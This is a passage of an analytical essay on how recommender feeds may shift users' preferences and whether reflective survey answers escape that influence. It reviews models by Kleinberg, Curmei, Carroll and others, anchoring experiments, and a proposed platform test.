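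The platform observes $T$ but not $S$, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of content it has. If changes that lengthen sessions also lower survey scores, the content resembles junk food. If session length and survey scores both rise, the platform can rely more on its behavioural data. It could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and use the extra time they spent to estimate $p$.

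In this model, exposure cannot change what the reflective self values, because each item's value is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. A platform can change $\bar{v}$ by showing different videos, but a given kind of video is worth as much to a user after a year on the app as on the first day. Only the user's appetite changes, and only within a session. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat users as static, and they leave habit formation to future work.

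This limits what the platform can learn from the surveys, since the model assumes that answers measure $S$, possibly with noise. If a year of gripping videos makes people value such videos more, survey scores could rise along with session length. The platform would then conclude that its content had been good for users from the start. Asking people how long they intend to spend has a similar weakness, because they may come to plan longer sessions.

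A later model, in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), also has two selves, but here the reflective one decides whether to watch an item and the impulsive one decides for how long. A person's intentions can differ from one session to the next, but the reward from an item depends only on the item and that session's intention, with no separate term for what the person has seen before.

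### Three rules for changing preferences

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) let exposure change preferences. They represent a person's preference $P_t$ as a list of numbers, one for each feature of the content, and an item $x_t$ as a list of the same length. To get the person's rating $y_t$, they multiply the matching numbers, sum the products ($P_t \cdot x_t$), and add noise. They give three rules for how $P_t$ changes after the person sees an item, each with a rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

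The rule for mere exposure is

$$P_{t+1} - P_t = \gamma\,(x_t - P_t)$$

so the preference moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the item, whether or not the person enjoyed it. At $\gamma = 0.1$, ten showings of the same item cover about 65% of the distance.

Under this rule, exposure can lower liking as well as raise it. With a single feature, someone with a preference of 2 would rate an item at position 1 as 2, but after one more showing, both their preference and their rating would fall to 1.9. The rule also has no term for boredom, although liking for repeated pictures often rises and then falls.

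Operant conditioning is the tendency to do more of what has been rewarding and less of what has been unpleasant. Curmei and colleagues express it through surprise, $z_t$:

$$P_{t+1} - P_t = \gamma\,|z_t|\,\big(\operatorname{sgn}(z_t)\,x_t - P_t\big)$$

$$z_t = \arctan(y_t - \bar{y}_t)$$

Here $\bar{y}_t$ is an average of the person's earlier ratings in which recent ones count more, so it stands for what they have come to expect. The arctangent keeps a very large surprise from having an unlimited effect, and $\operatorname{sgn}(z_t)$ is 1 for a pleasant surprise and −1 for a disappointment. A better-than-expected item draws the preference towards itself, and a disappointing one pushes it towards the opposite, $-x_t$. (The published formula subtracts the rating from the average, which would reverse the two cases. The version above follows the paper's verbal description.)

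Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of feelings to return to their usual level after a change. Its rule is

$$P_{t+1} - P_t = \gamma\,(P_{\text{base}} - P_t)$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is a fixed baseline preference. The item does not appear in the formula, so the return happens whatever the feed shows. The experiments behind this rule were short. In one, happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. That shows enjoyment fading, but it is weak evidence that a person's taste returns to a fixed point over months.

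The effects can also operate together. Suppose a feed shows the same item every time to someone subject to both mere exposure and hedonic adaptation, at rates $\gamma_M$ and $\gamma_H$. The two pulls balance at

$$P^* = \frac{\gamma_M\,x + \gamma_H\,P_{\text{base}}}{\gamma_M + \gamma_H}$$

With the rates the researchers use in simulations, 0.1 and 0.01, the preference settles about 91% of the way from the baseline to the item.

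In one set of simulations of operant conditioning, users' preferences swing back and forth. A user's interest grows while the items exceed expectations, but expectations rise to match, and then a slight disappointment causes interest to decline into boredom. The researchers who ran the simulations know of no such pattern in psychology, which may mean that their formula is wrong.

In another simulation, Curmei and colleagues compared an ordinary recommender with one that showed only items in the direction the user's estimated preferences had just moved. The second recommender did worse when preferences were fixed, but with mere exposure it achieved a better combination of average rating and variety than the ordinary one, because it kept pushing users' tastes in a circle. A platform that judged recommenders by those two measures would then choose the one that interfered more with what its users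 liked.

A recommender can predict users' preferences accurately and still influence them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that assumes fixed preferences while its users drift towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions it still learns their preferences. But if it relies heavily on its current best guess and rarely tries anything else, it can polarise its users.

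These results describe mathematical models. Curmei and colleagues did not test their rules on data from a working platform, and they say the rules need such a test before anyone uses them to model real users.

### Penalising a departure from a baseline

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues propose predicting how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a platform launches it. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose to estimate each user's preferences and how these change. The platform then simulates the same users with the new recommender and compares the results with a baseline.

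They use two baselines. One is the user's starting preferences, $P_0$. The other is $P_t^{\text{rnd}}$, the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which is a contestable stand-in for having no recommender. The distance from either baseline is the extra value that the user gets from the chosen items only because their preferences have moved:

$$D = E \sum_t \left( x_t \cdot P_t - x_t \cdot P_t^{\text{baseline}} \right)$$

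Penalising both distances and rescaling gives an objective of the form

$$E \sum_t \left( x_t \cdot P_t + \nu_1\, x_t \cdot P_0 + \nu_2\, x_t \cdot P_t^{\text{rnd}} \right)$$

The first term measures how well the items suit users' preferences by then. A recommender can raise this term by making users easier to please. The other two terms, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, reward the recommender for choosing items that users would have liked without that change.

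The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. They made users' choices more predictable when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift preferences there. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy.

A short-sighted recommender maximised immediate engagement. Two others used reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximise a score over a longer period. One of these two had the penalty, with all three terms weighted equally. The table gives the three recommenders' average scores over 1,000 simulated histories when the researchers used the users' true preferences for both training and evaluation.

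| How well the chosen items suit | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender scored best on the preferences users ended up with, but it chose items that had almost no value under their starting preferences. The penalty greatly increased the total score, as expected, because it trained the recommender to maximise that total. It also lowered the score on current preferences by about 30%, which is more informative. The paper calls this drop slight, but a company might not consider it so.

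A real platform doesn't know its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the test with a model trained on simulated choices. Under true preferences, the recommender with the penalty scored a total of 15.52 and the one without it scored 3.36. The trained model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the second total at 7.17, more than twice the true value, for the recommender that shifted users' preferences most. A platform that required a minimum estimated score could therefore approve a recommender that should fail.

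Carroll and colleagues use "preferences" to mean whatever drives a user's next choice, and they acknowledge that this does not capture longer-term preferences. To apply their method to reflective answers, a platform would also have to model $f$, the way people turn a preference into an answer.

### A limit on cumulative influence

A penalty puts a price on influence, so a recommender can still shift people a long way if the gain in engagement is large enough. In *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper from January 2026, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose a limit instead. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's preferences at time $t$, including both passing wants and long-held values. For a system $\pi$ and a baseline system $\pi_0$, they define the distance

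$$\Delta(t) = d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

and require that

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

$B$ is a budget for total influence over the whole period. The sum counts a lasting shift again at every step, so a small shift that persists can use as much of the budget as a large one that soon fades. The baseline would depend on the setting. For a teaching system, it could be a human tutor.

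Kanwal and Tran also count how a system asks for input as part of its interaction with the person. A survey card would therefore use some of the budget if answering it changed what people valued. The budget also limits how far a system could win people's approval at the end by changing what they value.

The paper presents $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person can be from the baseline at any moment, so a system could move the person that full distance in one step. The distance also compares averages, so a system equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could have a measured influence of zero. Measuring the distance for each possible history first, and then averaging, would avoid this.

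Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance measure, the size of the budget or the baseline, and they report no experiment. They describe the form a limit could take, but a platform could not yet check whether it was staying within one.

### Recent tests with user data

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have data relevant to these models, but none measures whether exposure changes what people say they like. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) comes close, with a five-week experiment at Netflix on eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more of one category, such as unscripted shows, and less of the others. The researchers ran it to check their estimates of how recommendations affect viewing. Surveying these groups afterward, as suggested earlier for Meta's users, could have shown whether their answers had changed.

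*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the preferences in the profiles of 1,583 news service users with the articles the service recommended and the articles the users clicked. Because the data contain only each person's current profile, without a complete history of edits, they can show whether profiles and clicks agree but not whether years of recommendations changed the profiles. *MEMOIR* (2026) follows people over time, using Amazon reviews. It measures how much their average ratings and the categories they review vary between periods, which would capture drift from any source, such as a new baby or hobby.

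*SimUSER* (2025) tested 50 simulated users, each run by a language model, on a film site that recommended only action and horror. The simulated users rated these genres higher over time, particularly after 20 pages, and tended to rate very different genres lower. This resembles the mere-exposure rule, but the language models may be reproducing ideas from their training text about how people react to repetition. The paper calls for further validation.

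Direct evidence is scarce for practical reasons. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platform policies and short observation periods limit experiments with real users, and that simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

### A worked example

An invented illustration, which does not come from any of these papers, shows why the missing numbers matter. Let $r$ be the share of woodworking videos that a person says, after reflection, they would like in their feed, and $s$ the share they get. Each week, their answer moves towards the feed at rate $b$ and back towards its starting value $r_0$ at rate $k$:

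$$r_{t+1} = r_t + b\,(s_t - r_t) + k\,(r_0 - r_t)$$

The platform ranks on these answers but always shows slightly more than people ask for, perhaps because it also gives some weight to watch time. Then $s_t = r_t + d$, and

$$r_{t+1} = r_t + bd + k\,(r_0 - r_t)$$

The answer stops moving when the upward push $bd$ equals the pull back, which happens at

$$r^* = r_0 + \frac{bd}{k}$$

Suppose the person starts by asking for 30% woodworking and gets 40%, so $r_0 = 0.30$ and $d = 0.10$.

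| Sensitivity to the feed, $b$ | Rate of return, $k$ | Where the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0 | Keeps rising, and reaches 0.90 after 60 weeks |
| 0.02 | 0 | Keeps rising, and reaches 0.90 after 300 weeks |

At 0.90 the feed consists entirely of woodworking, and from then on the answer creeps towards its limit of 1.

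Much of the shift at high sensitivity comes from the platform's repeated re-ranking. If the platform had fixed woodworking at 40% of the feed and ignored later answers, a person with $b = 0.10$ and $k = 0.05$ would have settled at about 0.37. Re-ranking on their rising answers takes them to 0.50.

The platform would not notice this by comparing what people ask for with what they get, because the gap stays at ten percentage points. The person asks for 30% and gets 40% at the start, and asks for 50% and gets 60% at the end.

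The person might not notice either. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies a similar equation for opinions, in which users click less whenever they have moved too far from their original view. In theory this can protect them from drifting, because their chance of clicking falls towards zero if the recommendations and their friends' opinions are far enough from that view. But this requires them to remember what they used to think, and someone who now sincerely wants 50% woodworking may see nothing to correct.

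If reflective answers are less sensitive to exposure than quick ones, $b$ is smaller and so is the shift, but the shift is zero only if $b$ or $d$ is zero. The rate of return matters just as much, because halving $k$ cancels the effect of halving $b$. In the table, an answer with a sensitivity of only 0.02 still settles at 0.50 if it returns at a rate of 0.01. Some reflective preferences could behave this way, since values that are slow to change may also be slow to change back.

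The value of $k$ also determines whether the change is a preference shift. After the platform stops showing extra woodworking, the answer stays where it is if $k$ is zero and returns to 0.30 if $k$ is above zero, although the return may take years.

The effect of a limit on influence would also depend on $b$ and $k$. Suppose a regulator allowed a shift of no more than 0.10 from the starting answer. With $b = 0.10$ and $k = 0.05$, the platform could show at most five percentage points more woodworking than people asked for. With $b = 0.02$ and the same $k$, it could show up to 25 points more. The platform would need to know its users' $b$ and $k$ to tell whether it was within the limit.

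A randomised experiment could estimate $k$. Suppose one group saw extra woodworking for some weeks, and then both groups returned to the same ranking rule. In this model, the difference between their average answers would shrink by a fraction $k$ each week, whatever the value of $b$. After ten weeks, an initial difference of 0.10 would fall to about 0.06 if $k$ were 0.05, and to about 0.09 if $k$ were 0.01.

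## Whether reflection escapes exposure effects: the arguments

In the woodworking model, a person's reflective answer resists the feed only if its sensitivity, $b$, is low. One argument holds that reflection cannot solve the shaping problem, because people have to reflect with materials that the feed has helped to supply. It has six steps:

1. People who reflect on what they want to see use their beliefs about the content, their standards for judging it and the alternatives they compare it with.
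2. Exposure changes these beliefs, standards and comparisons.
3. If people judge with materials that exposure has changed, their judgment carries the influence of that exposure.
4. Reflective answers therefore carry the influence of past exposure.
5. Asking people whether they approve of the standards they used calls for more reflection, so steps 1 to 4 apply again.
6. Reflective elicitation therefore never removes the influence of exposure, and only moves it to another layer of judgment.

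Suppose a man has watched woodworking videos for a year. When the platform asks him to think about how many he wants, he recalls the videos it chose for him, judges them by their presenters' standards for good work, and compares them with whatever else is in his feed. If it then asks whether he approves of those standards, he may rely on what the same presenters taught him.

### Testing the steps

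A feed supplies only some of what people draw on when they reflect. A student deciding whether to watch less before bed can consider tomorrow's exam, how tired she was last week and what her sister says about her phone use. Her answer may depend more on these than on anything the platform showed her.

The evidence that exposure changes beliefs is stronger than the evidence that it changes standards. Foreign news led the students in Beijing to judge their government more harshly, but it did not clearly change the standards they applied. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a chronic illness can change even a person's meta-preferences. Several years of using a feed might have a similar but weaker effect, or none.

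Exposure can also change a material without changing the answer. Let $R$ be a reflective answer, $B$ the person's beliefs, $S$ their standards, $C$ their comparisons and $E$ their exposure, and treat each as a single number. If $R = h(B, S, C)$, then

$$\frac{dR}{dE} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial B}\frac{dB}{dE} + \frac{\partial h}{\partial S}\frac{dS}{dE} + \frac{\partial h}{\partial C}\frac{dC}{dE}$$

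Each term multiplies how much the answer depends on one material by how much exposure changes that material. A term is zero if either factor is zero, and terms with opposite signs can cancel. After a year of watching, the man might find woodworking videos more useful than he had thought but also be fussier about them, and so ask for as many as before. The first four steps therefore show that exposure can influence reflective answers, but not by how much.

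Asking again at a higher level does repeat the difficulty, though not necessarily at full strength. Suppose that each further question passes on a share $\lambda$ of the influence in the previous answer and adds an influence $q$ through its own wording. If $i_n$ is the influence in the $n$th answer, then

$$i_{n+1} = \lambda i_n + q$$

and when $\lambda$ is below 1, the influence settles at $q/(1-\lambda)$. With invented values of $\lambda = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, an influence that starts at 1 falls to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, and approaches 0.2. It never reaches zero, but four-fifths of it eventually disappears. With the same values, an influence that starts at 0.1 rises towards 0.2, so extra questions make that answer worse. If $\lambda$ is 1 or more, asking again never helps. This may have been the position of the people who argued for political opinions that the researchers had falsely attributed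 to them.

### Which of their own answers people trust

In practice, people can run out of answers after a question or two. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) reproduces emails in which Sugden and the psychologist Kahneman debated whether people have a "true self" whose preferences should count. Kahneman thought people often know which of their conflicting answers represents them better.

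In one of his examples, people had to decide whether to buy a theatre ticket after losing either a ticket or cash worth the same amount. He had observed informally that people who considered the lost ticket first often said they would not buy another, then changed their minds after considering the lost cash. People who considered the lost cash first said they would buy a ticket and kept to that answer when they considered the lost ticket.

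The problem about lives saved or lost, which the philosophers also faced, gave a different result. People who saw that their answers conflicted were "dumbfounded" and felt that neither wording revealed what they really preferred.

Sugden's objection is close to the fifth step of the argument. People's views about which situation brings out their true self may depend on the situation they are in when asked. If they endorse their calm answers when calm and their excited answers when excited, appealing to the true self cannot decide between the two sets of answers. In the ticket example, people reached the same answer from both directions, which is the kind of evidence Kahneman's view needs, but this was an informal observation about a single problem.

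### Influence without distortion

Even if exposure can influence every layer of judgment, it need not influence them all equally. If it moved quick answers by half a point and reflective answers by a tenth of a point, a platform would have a good reason to ask for reflective answers, even though exposure would influence both.

Not every influence is objectionable, either. A viewer who learns from one video that a popular health presenter sells the supplements he recommends will rate his other videos lower. Exposure has improved her judgment. The six steps also apply to the influence of parents, teachers and friends. If those steps discredited reflective answers about a feed, they would discredit every considered judgment, including the judgment that the argument is sound.

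A critic of feeds therefore needs a further premise about how a feed differs from a teacher. Ashton and Franklin suggest one when they describe manipulation as a deliberate change of preferences by an outside party, without the person's permission. They think people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. On this view, the difference depends on who changed the preference and whether the person agreed to it. But "deliberate" is hard to apply to a recommender, because one that maximises watch time can shift people's tastes without any engineer intending it.

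### Discovered and constructed preferences

Exposure can distort a person's answer only if the person has an undistorted preference behind it. Economists and psychologists disagree about whether people have such preferences.

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott argued that people have coherent preferences but do not always act on them. Under his discovered preference hypothesis, biases can sway people's choices in unfamiliar tasks, but with enough incentive, practice and feedback, their considered choices reflect stable preferences. On this account, a person's first ratings of woodworking videos may be erratic, but after 50 videos they know what they like. Exposure would then help people find their reflective preferences without changing them.

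However, people can stop discovering their preferences too early. *Preference Discovery* presents a model in which people's choices become consistent with a stable ranking that still differs from their underlying preferences, and the error can last a lifetime. People are especially likely not to discover that they like things they rarely encounter or initially expect to dislike. A feed that shows people what it predicts they will enjoy gives them few chances to correct such mistakes. The feedback is also uneven, because viewers learn within seconds whether a video is funny but may never learn whether they would have preferred to spend the evening differently.

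Sugden and his colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis in experiments on risky choices and found that people often continued to violate the standard theory of rational choice after repeated experience with real money at stake. Kahneman objected that Plott explained stable choices by preferences and unstable ones by psychology. He compared this to assuming that only illusions, not accurate vision, need explaining. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the illusion shows how they judge distance at other times. Similarly, the processes that make survey answers change with the wording may also produce the answers that look stable.

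The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic developed the constructed preference view, which is that people often have no ready-made preference and build one when asked, using whatever the question makes easy to consider. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment in which people assessed two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, while the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. The candidate with the clean record did better when people assessed the two separately, presumably because a number of jobs is hard to judge by itself. When people compared them side by side, they preferred the one offering 5,000 jobs.

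This view allows for real likes and dislikes, but it implies that a question such as "How many woodworking videos do you want?" may have no answer until someone asks it.

### Orderly prices from an arbitrary number

Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about \$70. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random device determined which of the two answers would count.

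The table compares the average prices from the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | \$8.64 | \$26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | \$16.09 | \$55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | \$8.64 | \$27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | \$11.73 | \$37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | \$12.82 | \$30.00 | 2.3 |
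| Belgian chocolates | \$9.55 | \$20.64 | 2.2 |

The digits have no bearing on what a keyboard is worth, yet the students priced the products consistently relative to one another. More than 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. The rare wine's average price was 36% higher than the other wine's among students with the lowest numbers and 35% higher among those with the highest.

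Ariely and colleagues suggest that a first decision becomes a precedent. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between \$5 and \$30 for the average wine but has no exact figure in mind. Her number is 25, and she happens to agree to pay \$25. To stay consistent, she must then value the average wine at \$25 or more and the rare wine at more than that.

The students might not have known what the products were worth, so the researchers used an unpleasant sound that people could hear before they priced it. Ninety students said whether they would listen to it again for an amount based on the first three digits of their social security number, so that 678 became \$6.78. They then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Students with numbers above the median asked for \$5.76 on average, and the rest asked for \$3.55. Both groups wanted more money for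 longer sounds.

The order of the questions had a similar effect. Students who priced the 600-second sound first asked for \$5.16, while those who priced it last, after two shorter sounds, asked for \$7.15. Each group adjusted sensibly from its own first answer.

In another experiment, 44 students priced three different but similarly unpleasant sounds. Before each one, they considered a suggested payment, which rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for half of them and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the others. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three amounts, but those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63. If the students had treated the amounts as information, the order should have made little difference.

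### Why consistency does not prove authenticity

A simple formula shows what consistency can miss. Suppose that a person's price for item $i$ is

$$V_i = a\,k_i$$

where $k_i$ reflects the item's quality or length and $a$ is a base level that the starting number has set. The ratio of any two prices is

$$\frac{V_i}{V_j} = \frac{k_i}{k_j}$$

and $a$ drops out. Comparing a person's answers with each other therefore cannot reveal whether $a$ is arbitrary. To find out, researchers have to compare people who received different starting numbers by chance.

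The same problem could arise on a feed. A user may always sincerely ask for more repair videos than carving videos, but the total amount of woodworking they ask for may depend on the mix they happened to see first.

Agreement between people can be just as misleading. Ariely and colleagues also had students bid against each other, in groups of six to eight, to be paid for hearing the sound. Bids within a group became more alike over nine rounds, but groups that started with a high number did not converge with those that started with a low one. The average payment was 59 cents in the high groups and 8 cents in the low ones. Users who deliberate together after years on the same platform could also converge around a shared starting point.

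The arbitrary starting number did not significantly change how the 90 students ranked the sound among 10 other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. This fits Plott's view better than the prices do, since people may have had a stable sense of how unpleasant the sound was without knowing how to express it in dollars. But in a later experiment, a suggested duration changed how long people would listen to the sound to avoid a nasty drink, so the difficulty is not confined to money. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005), the same three researchers challenged the broader assumption that people know their own tastes.

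Other researchers have repeated the product experiment with mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found correlations between random numbers and selling prices of only −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original, and correlations close to zero for buying prices. Their students got the number from a computer and sat in a laboratory instead of a class. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, varied both features and still found strong anchoring, so neither seems to explain the weaker result.

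*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results on many kinds of judgment. It reports a large average effect, but smaller or no effects when the numbers are random or people have incentives to answer carefully. The product experiment used random numbers and gave people such incentives, so its threefold difference in price is probably unusually large. Even a much smaller effect would show that orderly answers can start from an arbitrary number.

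### Approval after a change

People may also be glad that exposure has changed them, as two invented users, Maya and Leo, both are. Maya disliked free jazz when it first appeared in her feed, but after a year she can hear when the players return to a theme, and she loves it. Leo used to get upset at prank videos that humiliate strangers. After a year of them he shrugs, and he thinks his old reaction was prudish.

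Approval is evidence that a change was good only if people are less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose that half of all changes are good, that 90% of people approve after a good change and that 85% approve after a bad one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved change was good is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.85} \approx 0.51$$

so approval tells us almost nothing. If only 30% of people approved after a bad change, the figure would be 75%. Leo's approval is weak evidence because the change removed the discomfort that would have led him to object.

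Other evidence can help tell the two cases apart. Maya can describe what she now hears, and other listeners can check it, while Leo has learned nothing new about pranks or their victims. If he became uncomfortable again after a month away, or when told to rely on reason as in Effron's experiment, his relaxed verdict would look like a passing effect of repetition.

But an acquired taste can be harmful. A viewer who develops a refined appreciation of gambling streams, for example, may lose his savings. A dulled reaction can also be good for someone, as when a medical student stops feeling faint at the sight of blood. To judge these changes, we have to consider how they affect people's lives as well as how they came about.

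Another possibility is to ask people in advance. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on good food. If recipe videos changed his taste, he would get something he already wanted. They propose that a recommender could tell people how a recommendation would change their preferences and ask for permission, a little like the content warnings on films. The recommender would have to be able to predict such changes. Asking in advance would also let the earlier self decide, who may know less. Maya, for example, might have refused a year of what she then considered noise.

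### A test a platform could run

A platform could measure how much exposure changes reflective answers. For 12 weeks, it would show extra woodworking videos to a randomly chosen group of users and none to another group. Half the exposed users would see repair videos for six weeks and then carving videos, and the other half would see them in the opposite order. Both groups would then watch the same unfamiliar woodworking videos and rate them on a five-point scale.

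The platform would give each user who agreed to answer either a quick question or a reflective one, in one of several wordings. It might ask whether a video was worth their time, whether they wanted more like it, or whether they would miss such videos. For the reflective version, the platform would ask users to pause, set aside their mood and consider how they wanted to spend their time. It would not ask them for written reasons, given the results of the poster study.

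Both groups would then see the same feed, without extra woodworking content, for eight weeks before the platform asked again. Half of each group would answer only after this break, because people who had answered earlier might base their second answer on their first.

Exposed and unexposed users' average answers may differ by one amount on the quick question and by another on the reflective question. To detect a 0.05-point difference between these two amounts, the platform would need about 18,000 answers in each of the four groups, twice as many per group as in the simpler test suggested for Meta's users.

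$D_R$ could be smaller only because people use less of the scale when they reflect. To check this, the platform could include a clearly bad video, such as one with half the sound missing. Suppose that in quick answers, exposure shifts ratings by 0.2 points and the bad video scores 2 points below a good one. If the figures for reflective answers are 0.1 and 1, the exposure effect is a tenth of the quality gap in both cases, so reflection has not reduced the influence of exposure relative to quality.

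| Result | Position it would support |
|---|---|
| Exposure moves reflective answers as much as quick ones, relative to quality | Reflection only moves the influence to another layer |
| Exposure moves reflective answers clearly less | Reflection gives partial protection |
| The differences disappear after the break | Exposure caused a passing state |
| Wording affects exposed users less than unexposed users, and the order of the videos makes no lasting difference | Experience helps people discover stable preferences |
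| Wording affects both groups equally, and users still favour whichever type of video they saw first | People construct their answers from the question and their early experience |

Real results might fall between these rows. A lasting difference would also leave open whether exposed users had discovered a taste or acquired one.

Suppose the exposed users still want more woodworking after the break, however the question is worded, and are glad their tastes changed. Suppose also that the unexposed users learn about these results and say they would rather not have their own tastes changed in this way. Because the platform formed the groups at random, each group shows roughly what the other would have been like with a different feed. The experiment can show what each group wants, but it cannot settle whose judgment should decide what new users see. It also cannot set the limit on influence that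 *Constructive Alignment* proposes, because people whose tastes the feed has changed may accept a higher limit than people whose tastes it has not changed.
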